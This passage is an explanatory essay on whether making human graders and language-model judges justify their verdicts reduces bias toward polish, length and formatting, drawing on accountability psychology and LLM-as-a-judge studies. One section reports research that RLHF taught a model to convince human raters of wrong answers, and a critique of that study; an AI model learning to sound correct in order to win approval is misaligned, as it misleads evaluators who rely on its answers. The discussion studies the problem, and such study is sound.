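# Requiring Graders to Justify Their Verdicts: Effects on Bias Toward Presentation

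## What a duty to give reasons is meant to fix

A justification requirement is a rule that graders must give reasons for their grades. Such rules exist in schools, staff appraisal and the evaluation of AI systems. One common purpose is to stop graders from rewarding an answer for how it looks.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, illustrate how padding can sway a grader with a question about which number is larger, 3.8 or 3.11. One answer correctly reads "3.8 > 3.11". The other reads "As we all know, in mathematics, 3.11 is greater than 3.8". In further versions of the wrong answer, one cites a textbook and another takes a tone of tragic regret. Writing 3.8 as 3.80 exposes the error in this toy example, but it stands in for answers whose errors take minutes or hours to find, such as a proof with one bad step or a program that fails only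 on large inputs.

The *grader* is the person or model that scores an answer or picks the better of two, and the *verdict* is that score or choice. *Substance* means the features the verdict should depend on, above all correctness. A *presentation cue* is a feature that can change the verdict but has no bearing on correctness, such as length, formatting, fluency, tone or a phrase like "as we all know".

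### How polish wins, and what follows

A grader can see an answer's length and confident tone at a glance, but checking whether it is correct takes work. A grader who is short of time or knowledge therefore has reason to rely on presentation. A tidy answer is weak evidence of a sound one, because people who take care over their arithmetic often take care over their layout. But relying on tidiness leads to wrong verdicts when the tidier answer in a pair is the less sound one.

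People show the habit when they grade AI answers. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators graded answers in three rounds and treated an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed a much larger set of judgments, 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users see answers from two unnamed models side by side and pick a winner. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for length, vocabulary, other formatting and the identity of the model. These are associations, and bold text may appear in answers that are better for unmeasured reasons. A longer answer may also be more complete.

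Language models now do much of this grading, a practice researchers usually call LLM-as-a-judge. A *model judge* is a language model that reads a question, one or two answers and some instructions, then returns a verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites earlier findings that model judges favor an authoritative tone and a fluent style. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured a preference for formatted text over plain prose with the same content.

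One bad verdict does little harm, but developers collect verdicts in bulk and train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those ratings. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This training directly targets only predicted approval, which can differ from whether a person approves and from whether the output is correct. If raters are swayed by polish, the reward model can learn the same bias, and the original model can learn to produce polished outputs.

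Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF made a model better at convincing people of wrong answers. They gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. In one setting, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the model had RLHF and 65.1% after it, while the model got no better at the task. This result is in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the story. The model in training received a version cut so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. Under those conditions, a model can hardly learn to answer correctly and may learn to sound correct instead. When the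 critics repaired one of the settings and used a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human graders, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The mechanism is still credible, but these studies have not established how large its effect is under ordinary training.

When Zilinskas and his coauthors adjusted the Compar:IA ranking for presentation, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more. A developer choosing a model from the unadjusted list may therefore be choosing partly on how it presents its answers. However, the adjusted list did not track outside measures of capability any better, so it should not be treated as the true order.

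### Writing reasons and having a reader

A person who must justify a grading verdict usually has to put reasons into words and also expects someone to read them. This expectation that one may have to justify one's judgment to someone else is called *accountability*. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers break it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. What the grader must answer for matters a good deal. Under *process accountability* it is how the grader reached the judgment, and under *outcome accountability* it is whether the judgment proved right.

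Some evidence suggests that putting reasons into words has an effect by itself. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, describe a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which people talked while they worked on a task. Their performance did not change when they only voiced their current thoughts, but it improved when the instructions asked for more, such as an explanation of their thinking. The studies concern cognitive tasks in general, so applying the finding to the grading of polished answers requires an extra assumption.

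*Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, 2002) reports experiments that show what a reader contributes. Students wrote a short essay and then graded it themselves on an 11-step scale. In the third experiment, students who expected no questions gave themselves 8.27 on average. Those who expected to defend their grades anonymously, in writing, to a graduate student who would scrutinize what they wrote gave themselves 7.94, which is not a significant difference. Those who expected to defend their grades under their own names gave themselves 7.21. Expecting to give reasons therefore had little effect unless the students could be identified.

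In a fourth experiment, students who had to defend their grades gave themselves 6.37 when they expected a harsh, judgmental reader and 7.78 when they expected a relaxed one. Students who heard about the harsh reader but did not have to defend their grades gave themselves 8.08.

The students gave their grades before justifying them, so the experiments measure only the effect of expecting a reader, not the effect of writing reasons down. In the anonymous group, only 28 of the 49 students who answered the question thought they would have to justify their grades, which may partly explain why the anonymous duty had so little effect.

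Telling a model judge to explain itself only requires it to write reasons, and the instruction does not name a reader or attach a consequence. The judge is usually asked to produce *chain-of-thought*, reasoning text that comes before the final output. In Soumik's version, it must write a step-by-step analysis before giving its verdict. A model trained on human text might behave differently when a prompt describes an audience, but that needs its own test. Findings about accountable people do not apply to prompted models just because both write a paragraph of reasons.

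The grader can write the reasons before the verdict (a *reasons-first* procedure) or after it (a *verdict-first* procedure). Either way, the reasons may be a *rationalization*, meaning acceptable grounds for a verdict that something else produced. For example, a grader who was swayed by padding can still write "clear and well explained". A stricter procedure, the *evidence lock*, requires the grader to record notes and quotations first, forbids editing them later, and requires the score to be based only on them. Requiring reasons could also backfire, because adding irrelevant information to relevant information can weaken a judgment (the *dilution effect*), and a grader searching for things to say may give more attention to irrelevant features.

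### A simple weighting model

A small model helps to show what a justification requirement would have to change. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Take pairs like the one about 3.8 and 3.11, where one answer is correct and plain and the other is wrong and polished. The grader forms an impression of how much better the correct answer is. Correctness adds *a* to that impression, the rival's polish subtracts *b*, and noise with standard deviation σ pushes it up or down at random. The grader picks the correct answer whenever the total comes out above zero. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance of that is

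Φ((*a* − *b*)/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a distance from the midpoint into a probability. Let *a* be 0.5, *b* be 0.6 and σ be 0.5. Then (*a* − *b*)/σ is −0.2, and the grader picks the correct answer about 42% of the time. The table also gives the chance that the grader returns the same verdict twice, if the noise is drawn afresh each time.

| Weight on substance (*a*) | Weight on presentation (*b*) | Noise (σ) | Picks the correct answer | Same verdict twice |
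|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 34% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 2% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 66% | 55% |

Halving the noise makes this grader less accurate. It tends to favor the wrong side of these pairs, and less noise means fewer verdicts flipped to the right side by chance. With a tenth of the noise, the grader is almost perfectly repeatable and almost always wrong. Cutting the weight on presentation to 0.3 raises accuracy to 66%. The grader with this lower weight and the one with half the original noise both repeat their verdicts 55% of the time, so counting repeated verdicts can't distinguish them, even though the first is right on two pairs in three and the second on one in three.

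When the correct answer is also the more polished one, the grader picks it with probability Φ((*a* + *b*)/σ). This is 99% for the original grader and 95% for the one that gives presentation less weight, a loss of only four percentage points. A test set made mostly of such pairs will therefore overstate the accuracy of a grader that gives presentation too much weight.

A duty to give reasons could change any of the three quantities. It might make graders steadier, make them check the arithmetic, or make them discount the padding. It could also raise *b*. A finding that graders became more consistent after they had to justify their verdicts does not show which of these effects occurred.

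### Accuracy, consistency, agreement and leniency

*Accuracy* is how often the verdict matches the truth, or the best available stand-in for it. *Consistency* is how often a grader repeats a verdict on the same material. Model judges can be consistent without being accurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them and found two whose verdicts were highly repeatable, with a reliability of at least 0.95 out of 1, but who favored an answer for its place in the prompt. For the worse of the two, Qwen 3 8B, answers in one of the two places won about 69% of the time, when an even-handed judge would have given each place half. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness in the output, can also make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Norman and his coauthors cite studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of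 their verdicts at a temperature of 0, and as few as 70% at a temperature of 1.

*Agreement* is how often a grader's verdicts match those of other graders. Some of it arises by chance, since two graders who each pass nine answers in ten at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking the observed agreement *p*ₒ and the agreement expected by chance *p*ₑ and computing (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), which is zero for the two random graders. But kappa cannot correct for a shared bias, because two graders who both favor padded answers will agree far more often than chance predicts. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the more repeatable of two small model judges (97.3% identical scores against 92.3%) tracked human ratings less closely. This shows that a more consistent judge can agree less with humans, but since human raters can share a bias too,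 it bears on accuracy only to the extent that they were right. Graders can also agree on a score but not on the grounds for it. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* explained their scores differently even when the scores were unanimous.

*Leniency* is how readily a grader gives a high score or a pass. Tetlock and Mellers separate it from skill using an idea from signal detection theory. They imagine three forecasters who must say which countries are building nuclear weapons. All three are equally good at telling suspicious cases from innocent ones, but each requires a different amount of evidence before raising the alarm. The most nervous forecaster misses few weapons programs but accuses many innocent countries. Similarly, a teacher who becomes stricter will pass fewer wrong answers and fail more right ones, without getting better at telling them apart. Accountable students in the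 essay experiments gave themselves lower grades than other students did, but they may only have been stricter, since there was no independent mark to show whose grades were more accurate.

### The cue-swap test

A *cue-swap test* checks whether a presentation cue affects a verdict by changing the cue, keeping the substance of the answers fixed and asking for the verdict again. For example, a grader could judge the plain pair of answers about 3.8 and 3.11, then judge it again with an invented textbook citation attached to the wrong answer. If the verdict changes, the citation may be the cause.

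A verdict that changes with the cue may also have changed by chance, so Lukassen and his coauthors send every original prompt twice. Their consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated, and their robustness rate is the share that stay the same when the cue changes. They attribute the difference to the cue. If a judge repeats 97 verdicts in 100 but keeps only 80 when the citation appears, the citation accounts for 17 of the changes. They used this method on eight models that return a probability for each option and write no reasons. Six repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on one set of questions, and all eight were biased on at least three of twelve tests.

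It matters which answer carries the cue. These models turned out to distrust the invented citations. With the citation on the worse answer, the typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, and with the citation on the better answer it fell to 41%. A tester who had tried only the worse answer would have reported an improvement, when the verdicts were following the citation all along. (Distrust of a made-up source may of course be good sense, and the experiment had no real citations to compare.)

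The test has other weak points. A grader who first picked the wrong answer can hardly be misled further, so *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measures bias only on items that the judge first got right. It is also hard to change only the presentation. When Lukassen and his coauthors had the better answer rewritten in an emotional tone, the typical model's accuracy dropped from 99% to 42%. But both answers in those pairs were correct, and "better" meant clearer and more coherent, so if the rewrite made the answer less clear, the judge had a fair reason to switch.

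Finally, a grader who always picks the first answer would pass the citation test. The remedy is to change the substance as well and check that the verdict changes. Lukassen and his coauthors include one such test. They break the reasoning of the better answer but keep its conclusion, and they count an unchanged verdict as an error.

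## How an expected audience changes the way graders read

The essay experiments showed that students grade themselves more strictly when they must answer for the grade, but did not show that they read more carefully. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied how expecting an audience changes people's thinking, argues that the effect depends mainly on whether people know what the audience thinks and whether they have already taken a position.

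### Three ways to prepare for an audience

Tetlock assumes that people like to save mental effort. People who know the audience's views and have not yet taken a position take the easy option of adopting those views, which Tetlock calls the *acceptability heuristic*. People who don't know the audience's views can best prepare by imagining what a critic might object to and dealing with it in advance. This is *preemptive self-criticism*. People who have already taken a position would look weak if they dropped it, so they look for reasons why it was right. This is *defensive bolstering*.

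A grader might do any of these. If she knows that the head examiner likes short answers, she can mark short answers up. If she knows nothing about the head examiner, she has to ask what might be wrong with her mark. And if she has already entered the mark, she can defend it. People can also combine the strategies, for instance by guessing the audience's position and moving partway toward it while thinking through objections.

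*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested the account on 325 people. Each participant wrote down thoughts and gave an opinion on four political issues, including capital punishment and affirmative action. Some believed everything they wrote was confidential. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of this second group knew nothing about the other person's politics, while others expected a consistent liberal or a consistent conservative. About half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and the others wrote them afterwards.

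Coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for *integrative complexity*, which is roughly how many sides of an issue a person sees and how well he or she connects them. A flat condemnation of the death penalty scores 1, while a comment that sets disgust at some crimes against the risk of executing an innocent person scores 3. Opinions in the table also run from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal views.

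| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People thought in the most complex ways when they faced an audience whose views they did not know and had not yet given an opinion. Among people who had already given an opinion, those who expected to justify it wrote simpler, more one-sided thoughts than those who did not. People who knew their audience's politics shifted their opinions toward the audience's.

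Surprisingly, that last shift appeared only among people who wrote down their thoughts first. Tetlock and his coauthors concluded that these participants had tried to see the issue as their future partner would, and had taken on some of that view. If they had been conforming without thinking, they should have moved just as far when they answered straight away. Their notes also changed. People who expected a liberal partner listed an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 0.78 for people who expected no partner.

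A grader may lean toward a reviewer's taste because she has thought about the answer as the reviewer would. Her written reasons may then be sincere, which makes this leaning more troubling for grading than simple flattery.

The experiment shows that an unknown audience made people consider more sides of an issue, but it can't show that they reached better conclusions, because political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer. The change was also modest, since the average of 2.05 is still below the score for a comment that simply recognizes two sides.

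### Legal evidence, essays and personality tests

Three earlier experiments come closer to measuring the quality of judgment. In the first, from 1983, Tetlock gave people evidence about a murder case and looked for a *primacy effect*, in which evidence counts for more because it comes early. The design resembles a cue-swap test, since the order of the evidence should not affect the verdict. According to the summary in Tetlock and Boettger's *Accountability* (1989), people who expected to justify their judgments remembered the evidence better and showed no primacy effect. Tetlock's theoretical chapter *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice* (1985) reports that the expectation helped only people who had it before they saw the evidence.

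This result is encouraging for anyone who wants graders to look past presentation, because a confident opening sentence or a tidy layout also makes an early impression. But the early evidence in a murder case is relevant to the verdict. The accountable participants gave due weight to relevant material that others had neglected and did not have to ignore anything, whereas graders would have to ignore presentation.

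The second experiment, published in 1985, concerned *over-attribution*, the tendency to conclude that a writer believes what an essay argues even when the writer had no choice about which side to take. People who expected to justify their impressions made this mistake less, apparently because they paid more attention to the pressure on the writer. Tetlock and his coauthors contrast this with expecting only to pass on impressions to someone who knows nothing about the subject, which made over-attribution worse. If the contrast holds for grading, writing comments for a reader who will take them on trust may have quite a different effect from defending a mark to someone who can check it.

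Later work on the same bias was less favorable to accountability. *Judgeability Concerns* (Corneille, Leyens and colleagues, 1999) found in three studies that accountability alone did not remove over-attribution when people had an essay to read. It may also fail in grading, where there is always an answer to read and the answer may be full of misleading signs.

The third experiment tested judgments that had correct answers. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to another 16. Tetlock and Kim also measured *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person who is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers gets about 70 right.

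One group expected to remain anonymous. A second learned before seeing the test-takers' first 16 answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing them. The second group made more accurate predictions than either of the others, had more appropriate levels of confidence and formed more complex impressions of the test-takers. The third group gained nothing from having to justify their predictions, even though they learned of the requirement before making any. They had presumably already read the answers in the usual way and formed an impression.

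Of the three results, this one most favors a justification requirement, because accountability improved accuracy. The improvement also seems to involve more than extra effort. Tetlock and his coauthors note that making a judgment task more important tends to increase overconfidence, whereas accountability reduced it here.

### What kind of audience helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also care about accuracy and about how people reach their judgments, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask about those judgments.

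Each condition removes a way of satisfying the audience without thinking hard. If the grader learns of the review late, she can defend what she already believes. If she knows the reviewer's views, she can adopt them. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject may accept any fluent paragraph, and one who cares only about finishing the batch may accept anything at all. If the grader thinks the reviewer has no business asking, she may resent the demand and do the minimum. (How much it matters whether reviewers ask about the method or the result is a large subject of its own.)

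In an interview with the journalist Julie Beck (2017), Tetlock added the condition that people must respect the audience, and said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Many ordinary justification rules meet few of these conditions. For example, graders given a box marked "explain your rating" aren't told who will read the explanation, and may reasonably suspect that no one will.

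Markman and Hirt (2002), in *Social Prediction and the "Allegiance Bias"*, directly tested the condition that the audience's views be unknown. They gave 44 fans of Indiana University's basketball team a packet of facts about an upcoming game against Michigan and asked them to predict the result. Some expected to justify their predictions face to face to an Indiana fan, some to a Michigan fan, and some to someone whose loyalties they did not know. Predictions leaned toward Indiana least in the group with the unknown listener, less even than in the group expecting a Michigan fan.

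The fans heard about the conversation after reading the packet but before describing how they thought the game would go. On a strict reading of Tetlock and Kim's result, that should have been too late to have an effect. The results may differ because the tasks did, or by chance, since each group had only about eleven people. It still makes sense for a grading scheme to follow the stricter rule and tell graders about the review before they open the first answer, since this takes no extra effort.

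Whether accountability helps also depends on the type of error. Markman and Hirt report Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion that early accountability to an unknown audience reduces biases that come from too little self-criticism or from neglecting relevant information. Some presentation bias fits this description. For example, a grader may pick the polished answer because she never checked the arithmetic, and expecting a demanding reader may get her to check it. But another grader may find the arithmetic error and still give credit for the layout, which she should ignore. Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability can make people use irrelevant information more.

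### Chaiken's test of arguments against likability

Unlike these experiments, an older study, Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), sets the content of a message against its appeal. Its abstract suggests a clearer result than its statistics support. Chaiken distinguished *systematic* processing, in which people work through the arguments, from *heuristic* processing, in which they rely on a simple rule, such as agreeing with people they like. She predicted that people who expected to discuss a topic would attend to the arguments, and that other people would judge the message by its speaker.

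Chaiken's first experiment began with 207 undergraduates, 183 of whom remained in the main analysis. Each read an interview with a university administrator who argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should change to a trimester system. He gave either two or six arguments. Earlier in the interview, he had either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them irresponsible and immature. All the students expected to return for a group discussion, some on the topic they had read about and the rest on the other topic. Chaiken then measured, on a 15-point scale, how much further the students' opinions leaned toward the administrator's position than those of a comparison group.

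| Expected to discuss | Likable, six arguments | Likable, two arguments | Unlikable, six arguments | Unlikable, two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interview's topic | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| A different topic | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Simple averages of these figures match the prediction. Among students who expected to discuss the topic, the four extra arguments added about 1.7 points of opinion change and likability added 0.6, and only the effect of the arguments was statistically significant. Among the other students, the extra arguments added 0.8 and likability added 1.4, and only the effect of likability was significant.

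An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing reliably. The prediction was that expecting a discussion would change how much arguments and likability mattered, so testing it requires comparing the groups directly. Chaiken made this comparison and reported *p* values of .24 for arguments and .25 for likability. Differences at least this large would be quite common even if the expectation had no effect.

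The evidence that the students read differently is stronger. Those who expected to discuss the topic spent longer on the interview and recalled more of its arguments, an average of 2.40 compared with 1.98 for the others. Their recall also correlated with how far their opinions had moved (.26), while in the other group there was almost no correlation (.06). Expecting a discussion probably made people read more closely, but it is much less clear whether it made them less susceptible to a likable speaker.

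When the administrator gave only two arguments, students who expected to discuss the topic moved 2.20 points if he was likable and 0.48 if he was not. The evidence that this case differs from the others is weak (*p* < .10). Still, Chaiken tentatively suggested, based on her second experiment, that attentive readers may rely on their impression of the speaker when the message gives them too little information. A grader who can't follow a proof is in much the same position even if she reads it closely, which should worry anyone designing a grading scheme.

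In that second experiment, 80 students in Toronto read either one argument for trimesters from a likable administrator or five from an unlikable one. Some read that the change would come in 1981 and others that it would come in 1985, when it would affect them less. Students given the distant date shifted their opinions by 4.68 points after reading the likable administrator's one argument and by 2.18 after reading the unlikable administrator's five. With the near date, the five arguments produced the larger shift, 3.73 points compared with 2.78, but that difference was not significant. This time the direct comparison between the two dates was significant. However, Chaiken varied how much the topic affected the students and did not tell them to expect a discussion, so the result supports her theory of careful reading but does not show how an expected audience changes reading.

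A deeper problem with using this study as evidence about grading is that the number of arguments is not the same as their quality, and an interview with six arguments is also longer than one with two. In a later chapter on heuristic persuasion, Chaiken lists a message's length and its number of arguments among the surface cues that people use to avoid careful thought. A student who was more impressed by six arguments than by two may have weighed each one, or may only have noticed that there were a lot of them. A grader who noticed only the number would reward a padded answer.

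A better test would vary the strength of the arguments. Chaiken cites a 1979 study by Petty and Cacioppo that did this. People with more at stake were more persuaded by strong arguments and less persuaded by weak ones. We would want graders to respond the same way, but the effect again came from personal involvement, not from an expected reader.

Later theory also suggests limits to what an audience could achieve. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) stress that systematic thinking requires both motivation and ability, which includes having enough time and knowledge. Expecting a reviewer can motivate a grader to check a program, but it doesn't give her the skill to do so. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, rejected the division into two kinds of processing and argued that people treat both arguments and facts about the speaker as evidence. If they are right, a grader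 who thinks harder won't necessarily shift her attention from presentation to substance, since she can also think harder about what to infer from the presentation.

### Advertising staff and their colleagues' tastes

Most of these experiments used students who expected to talk to a stranger, but graders usually answer to people they work with. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied that situation with professional staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. The participants first judged 12 advertisements privately, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Only some participants expected to account for their predictions, and some received more informative research than others. Brown estimated how much weight each person gave to the research and to their own private judgment.

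When they had to justify their predictions, account and research staff gave the research more weight and creative staff gave it less. Brown's explanation is that each group turned to the kind of reasons respected by the people it normally answers to. Supervisors of account and research staff favor numbers and analysis, while creative departments favor empathy and personal judgment.

The result is partly encouraging. Accountable staff relied more on their own judgment when the research they received was uninformative, so they were paying attention to the quality of the data. But accountability also made people more confident in their predictions, regardless of accuracy. Tetlock and Kim had found instead that confidence better matched accuracy among people who expected to justify themselves to an audience they knew little about.

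The two findings are consistent if professionals already have an audience in mind when they grade. Even if an organization doesn't tell its graders what a reviewer likes, they will infer it from past feedback and from their colleagues, so the audience's views are not really unknown to them. However, Brown did not vary the audience within each department, so differences in training and temperament could account for some of the divergence.

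### How far to trust this research

The experiments are mostly small. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger had about 40 people in each of their eight groups, Chaiken had 20 to 26 per group, and Markman and Hirt had about 11. A study with two groups of 20 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Small studies miss many real effects of ordinary size, and those that find a statistically significant effect tend to overestimate its size. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, though several laboratories have found evidence for the general pattern.

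Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) found 266 accountability experiments that met the criteria for their systematic review of publications up to 2016. This larger literature does not show that accountability reliably reduces bias. Hall and colleagues (2015) describe a "dark side" of accountability that includes increased age stereotyping, and repeat Lerner and Tetlock's finding that accountability weakens some biases and strengthens others. The increase in age stereotyping is a concern for grading because an applicant's age, like an answer's formatting, is easy to see and often irrelevant.

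### A reviewer who likes thorough-looking answers

Suppose a company pays graders to compare AI answers, and they know before they start that a senior reviewer will read a sample of their reasons. The reviewer is well informed, cares about accuracy and has every right to ask for those reasons. But the graders have noticed that she likes answers that look thorough, with headings, many points and a few references.

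This arrangement meets most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, but not the one that the audience's views be unknown. The research suggests that the graders will shift toward the reviewer's taste, and that having time to think will not prevent this. They may well read more closely than they would without a review, but they will look partly for visible thoroughness and cite it as a merit in their reasons.

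In the weighting model, closer reading could then lead a grader to give correctness more weight and still choose the wrong answer more often. With weights of 0.5 on correctness and 0.6 on polish, the original grader picked the correct, plain answer 42% of the time. If expecting a reviewer with unknown views raises the weight on correctness to 0.7 and leaves the weight on polish alone, the figure rises to 58%. If expecting the thoroughness-loving reviewer raises the weights to 0.7 on correctness and 0.9 on polish, the figure falls to 34%. These numbers are again invented.

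The obvious remedy is for the reviewer to keep her preferences to herself. Tetlock's 1985 chapter identified a related political arrangement as worth investigating, Alexander George's "multiple advocacy", in which people from different parts of an organization argue opposing cases and the leaders do not reveal their own views. Tetlock and Mellers see a similar danger in intelligence agencies, where analysts may shift toward the flawed views of the politicians they serve. In grading, though, each correction a reviewer makes reveals something about her preferences. Rotating reviewers with different tastes would make any one person's preferences less useful to the graders, provided the reviewers don't all like polish.

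Hiding the reviewer's taste also has a drawback. Tetlock and his coauthors considered the possibility that people who cannot predict their audience's views will choose the middle of the scale, where they are unlikely to disagree sharply with anyone. A grader who gives every answer a 6 out of 10 is no longer catering to the reviewer's taste, but is not reading the answers any better. Asking graders to choose between two answers removes the option of a middle score.

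A company could use a cue-swap test to find out how expecting a review affects graders' bias. It would give graders the same pairs of answers, once with padding on the wrong answer and once without. It would tell one group that the reviewer values thoroughness, a second only that someone will review their verdicts, and a third that no one will. If the padding changes more verdicts in the first group than in the third, the review is making the bias worse.

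## How giving reasons can make irrelevant features count more

Expecting a review can make grading worse even when the grader does not know whether the reviewer likes headings. Tetlock and Boettger found that expecting to justify a judgment strengthens the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the judgment. This happened even though participants learned of the audience early and did not know its views, conditions that usually encourage self-criticism.

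### Predictions about a student and a patient

In the experiment, 160 undergraduates read about two people. They predicted the grade average of Robert, a student, and rated from 1 to 11 how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser.

Some participants received only relevant facts. They learned that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and that David either had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem or wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. A second group also received irrelevant facts, such as that Robert played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and that David liked to tell jokes. A third group received extra relevant facts that supported the same conclusion as the first ones, and a fourth received relevant facts that supported opposite conclusions, such as that Robert studied 31 hours a week but found most of his courses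 boring.

Tetlock and Boettger treated a fact as irrelevant only if at least 80% of a separate group of students judged it to be of no value for the prediction. Another group confirmed that the facts remained uninformative when combined, and a third group confirmed that they did not suggest an average student. Facts that did might have given participants a good reason to predict an average grade.

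Half the participants believed that nobody, including the experimenter, would know their answers. The other half expected a taped interview about the kinds of information people use to form impressions. Everyone spent five minutes writing down thoughts before each prediction, so the experiment separates the effect of expecting an interview from the effect of putting thoughts into words. Participants were told to give the average if they felt they had no useful information. The average was 3.0 for Robert's grades and 6 for David's risk.

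The table shows how far the predictions were from those averages. Each of the 16 conditions had only ten people, but Tetlock and Boettger combined the favorable and unfavorable versions of each description, so each figure is the mean for 20 people.

| Facts supplied | Robert, no interview | Robert, interview | David, no interview | David, interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
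| Relevant and irrelevant | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Relevant, pointing both ways | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| More relevant facts, same direction | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

Adding irrelevant facts to the description weakened predictions by 45% for Robert and 38% for David among participants who expected no interview, and by 82% for both among those who expected one. Participants who expected an interview placed Robert about 0.6 of a grade point from the average when they knew only how long he studied, but only about 0.1 from it when they also read about his tennis and his cheerfulness.

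### Caution or a change in thinking

When accountable participants had only relevant facts, their predictions were as strong as everyone else's, and when they had extra supporting facts, their predictions were stronger. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that people who must defend a number pick a safe one near the middle. Such caution would have made their predictions milder whatever they had read.

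The accountable participants' notes also suggest that they were thinking differently. Tetlock and Boettger scored the notes for integrative complexity, on the same seven-point scale as in the study of political opinions. When the description of Robert included irrelevant facts, the average score was 2.10 among accountable participants and 1.50 among the others. When it gave only the relevant fact, the averages were nearly the same (1.35 and 1.40).

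Accountable participants worked hard to find meaning in the irrelevant facts. One read that Robert had never dated anyone for longer than two months and inferred that he was emotionally unstable and that this would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness showed he was superficial. A third took his sports as a sign of energy and expected him to do well. Participants with more complex notes tended to make weaker predictions, but complexity explained only part of the effect of accountability.

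A reader who can tell useful facts from useless ones would moderate a prediction a great deal after seeing contrary evidence and hardly at all after learning that David tells jokes. Participants who expected no interview did distinguish the two. Their predictions about David were 0.15 from the average when the evidence conflicted and 1.45 when the extra facts were irrelevant. For accountable participants the figures were 0.25 and 0.45, so they treated jokes and a skiing injury almost like evidence against their first impression. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability led people to use more information but did not make them better judges of its usefulness.

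Robert and David were invented, so nobody can check which predictions were right. Tetlock and Boettger also raise an objection to calling the effect an error. In ordinary conversation people assume that what they are told is relevant, and participants may have thought the experimenter wanted them to use every fact. An interview about the kinds of information people use probably strengthened that impression.

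Later evidence on this objection is mixed. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) reports no dilution when researchers gave people reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalyzed those data and found at most weak support for the conversational explanation. *The dilution effect*, a set of studies using witness testimony, found dilution even in a setting designed to minimize conversational assumptions.

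For grading, it may not matter much who is right, because graders also have reason to assume that the material they are given is relevant, particularly if the form has a box for comments on layout. Tetlock and Boettger expected dilution to disappear only when nobody could connect the extra information to the judgment, as with news of storms on Jupiter. Headings and references are easy to connect to the quality of an answer.

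### Padding in an average

A simple average shows how irrelevant features could soften the mark for a bad answer. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a grader scores each feature of an answer from −4 to 4 and forms an overall impression by taking a weighted average. The answer contains one serious error, which scores −4 and has a weight of 3. It also has four neutral features, such as a restatement of the question, which score 0 and have a weight of *w* each. The overall impression is

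(3 × (−4) + 4*w* × 0)/(3 + 4*w*) = −12/(3 + 4*w*).

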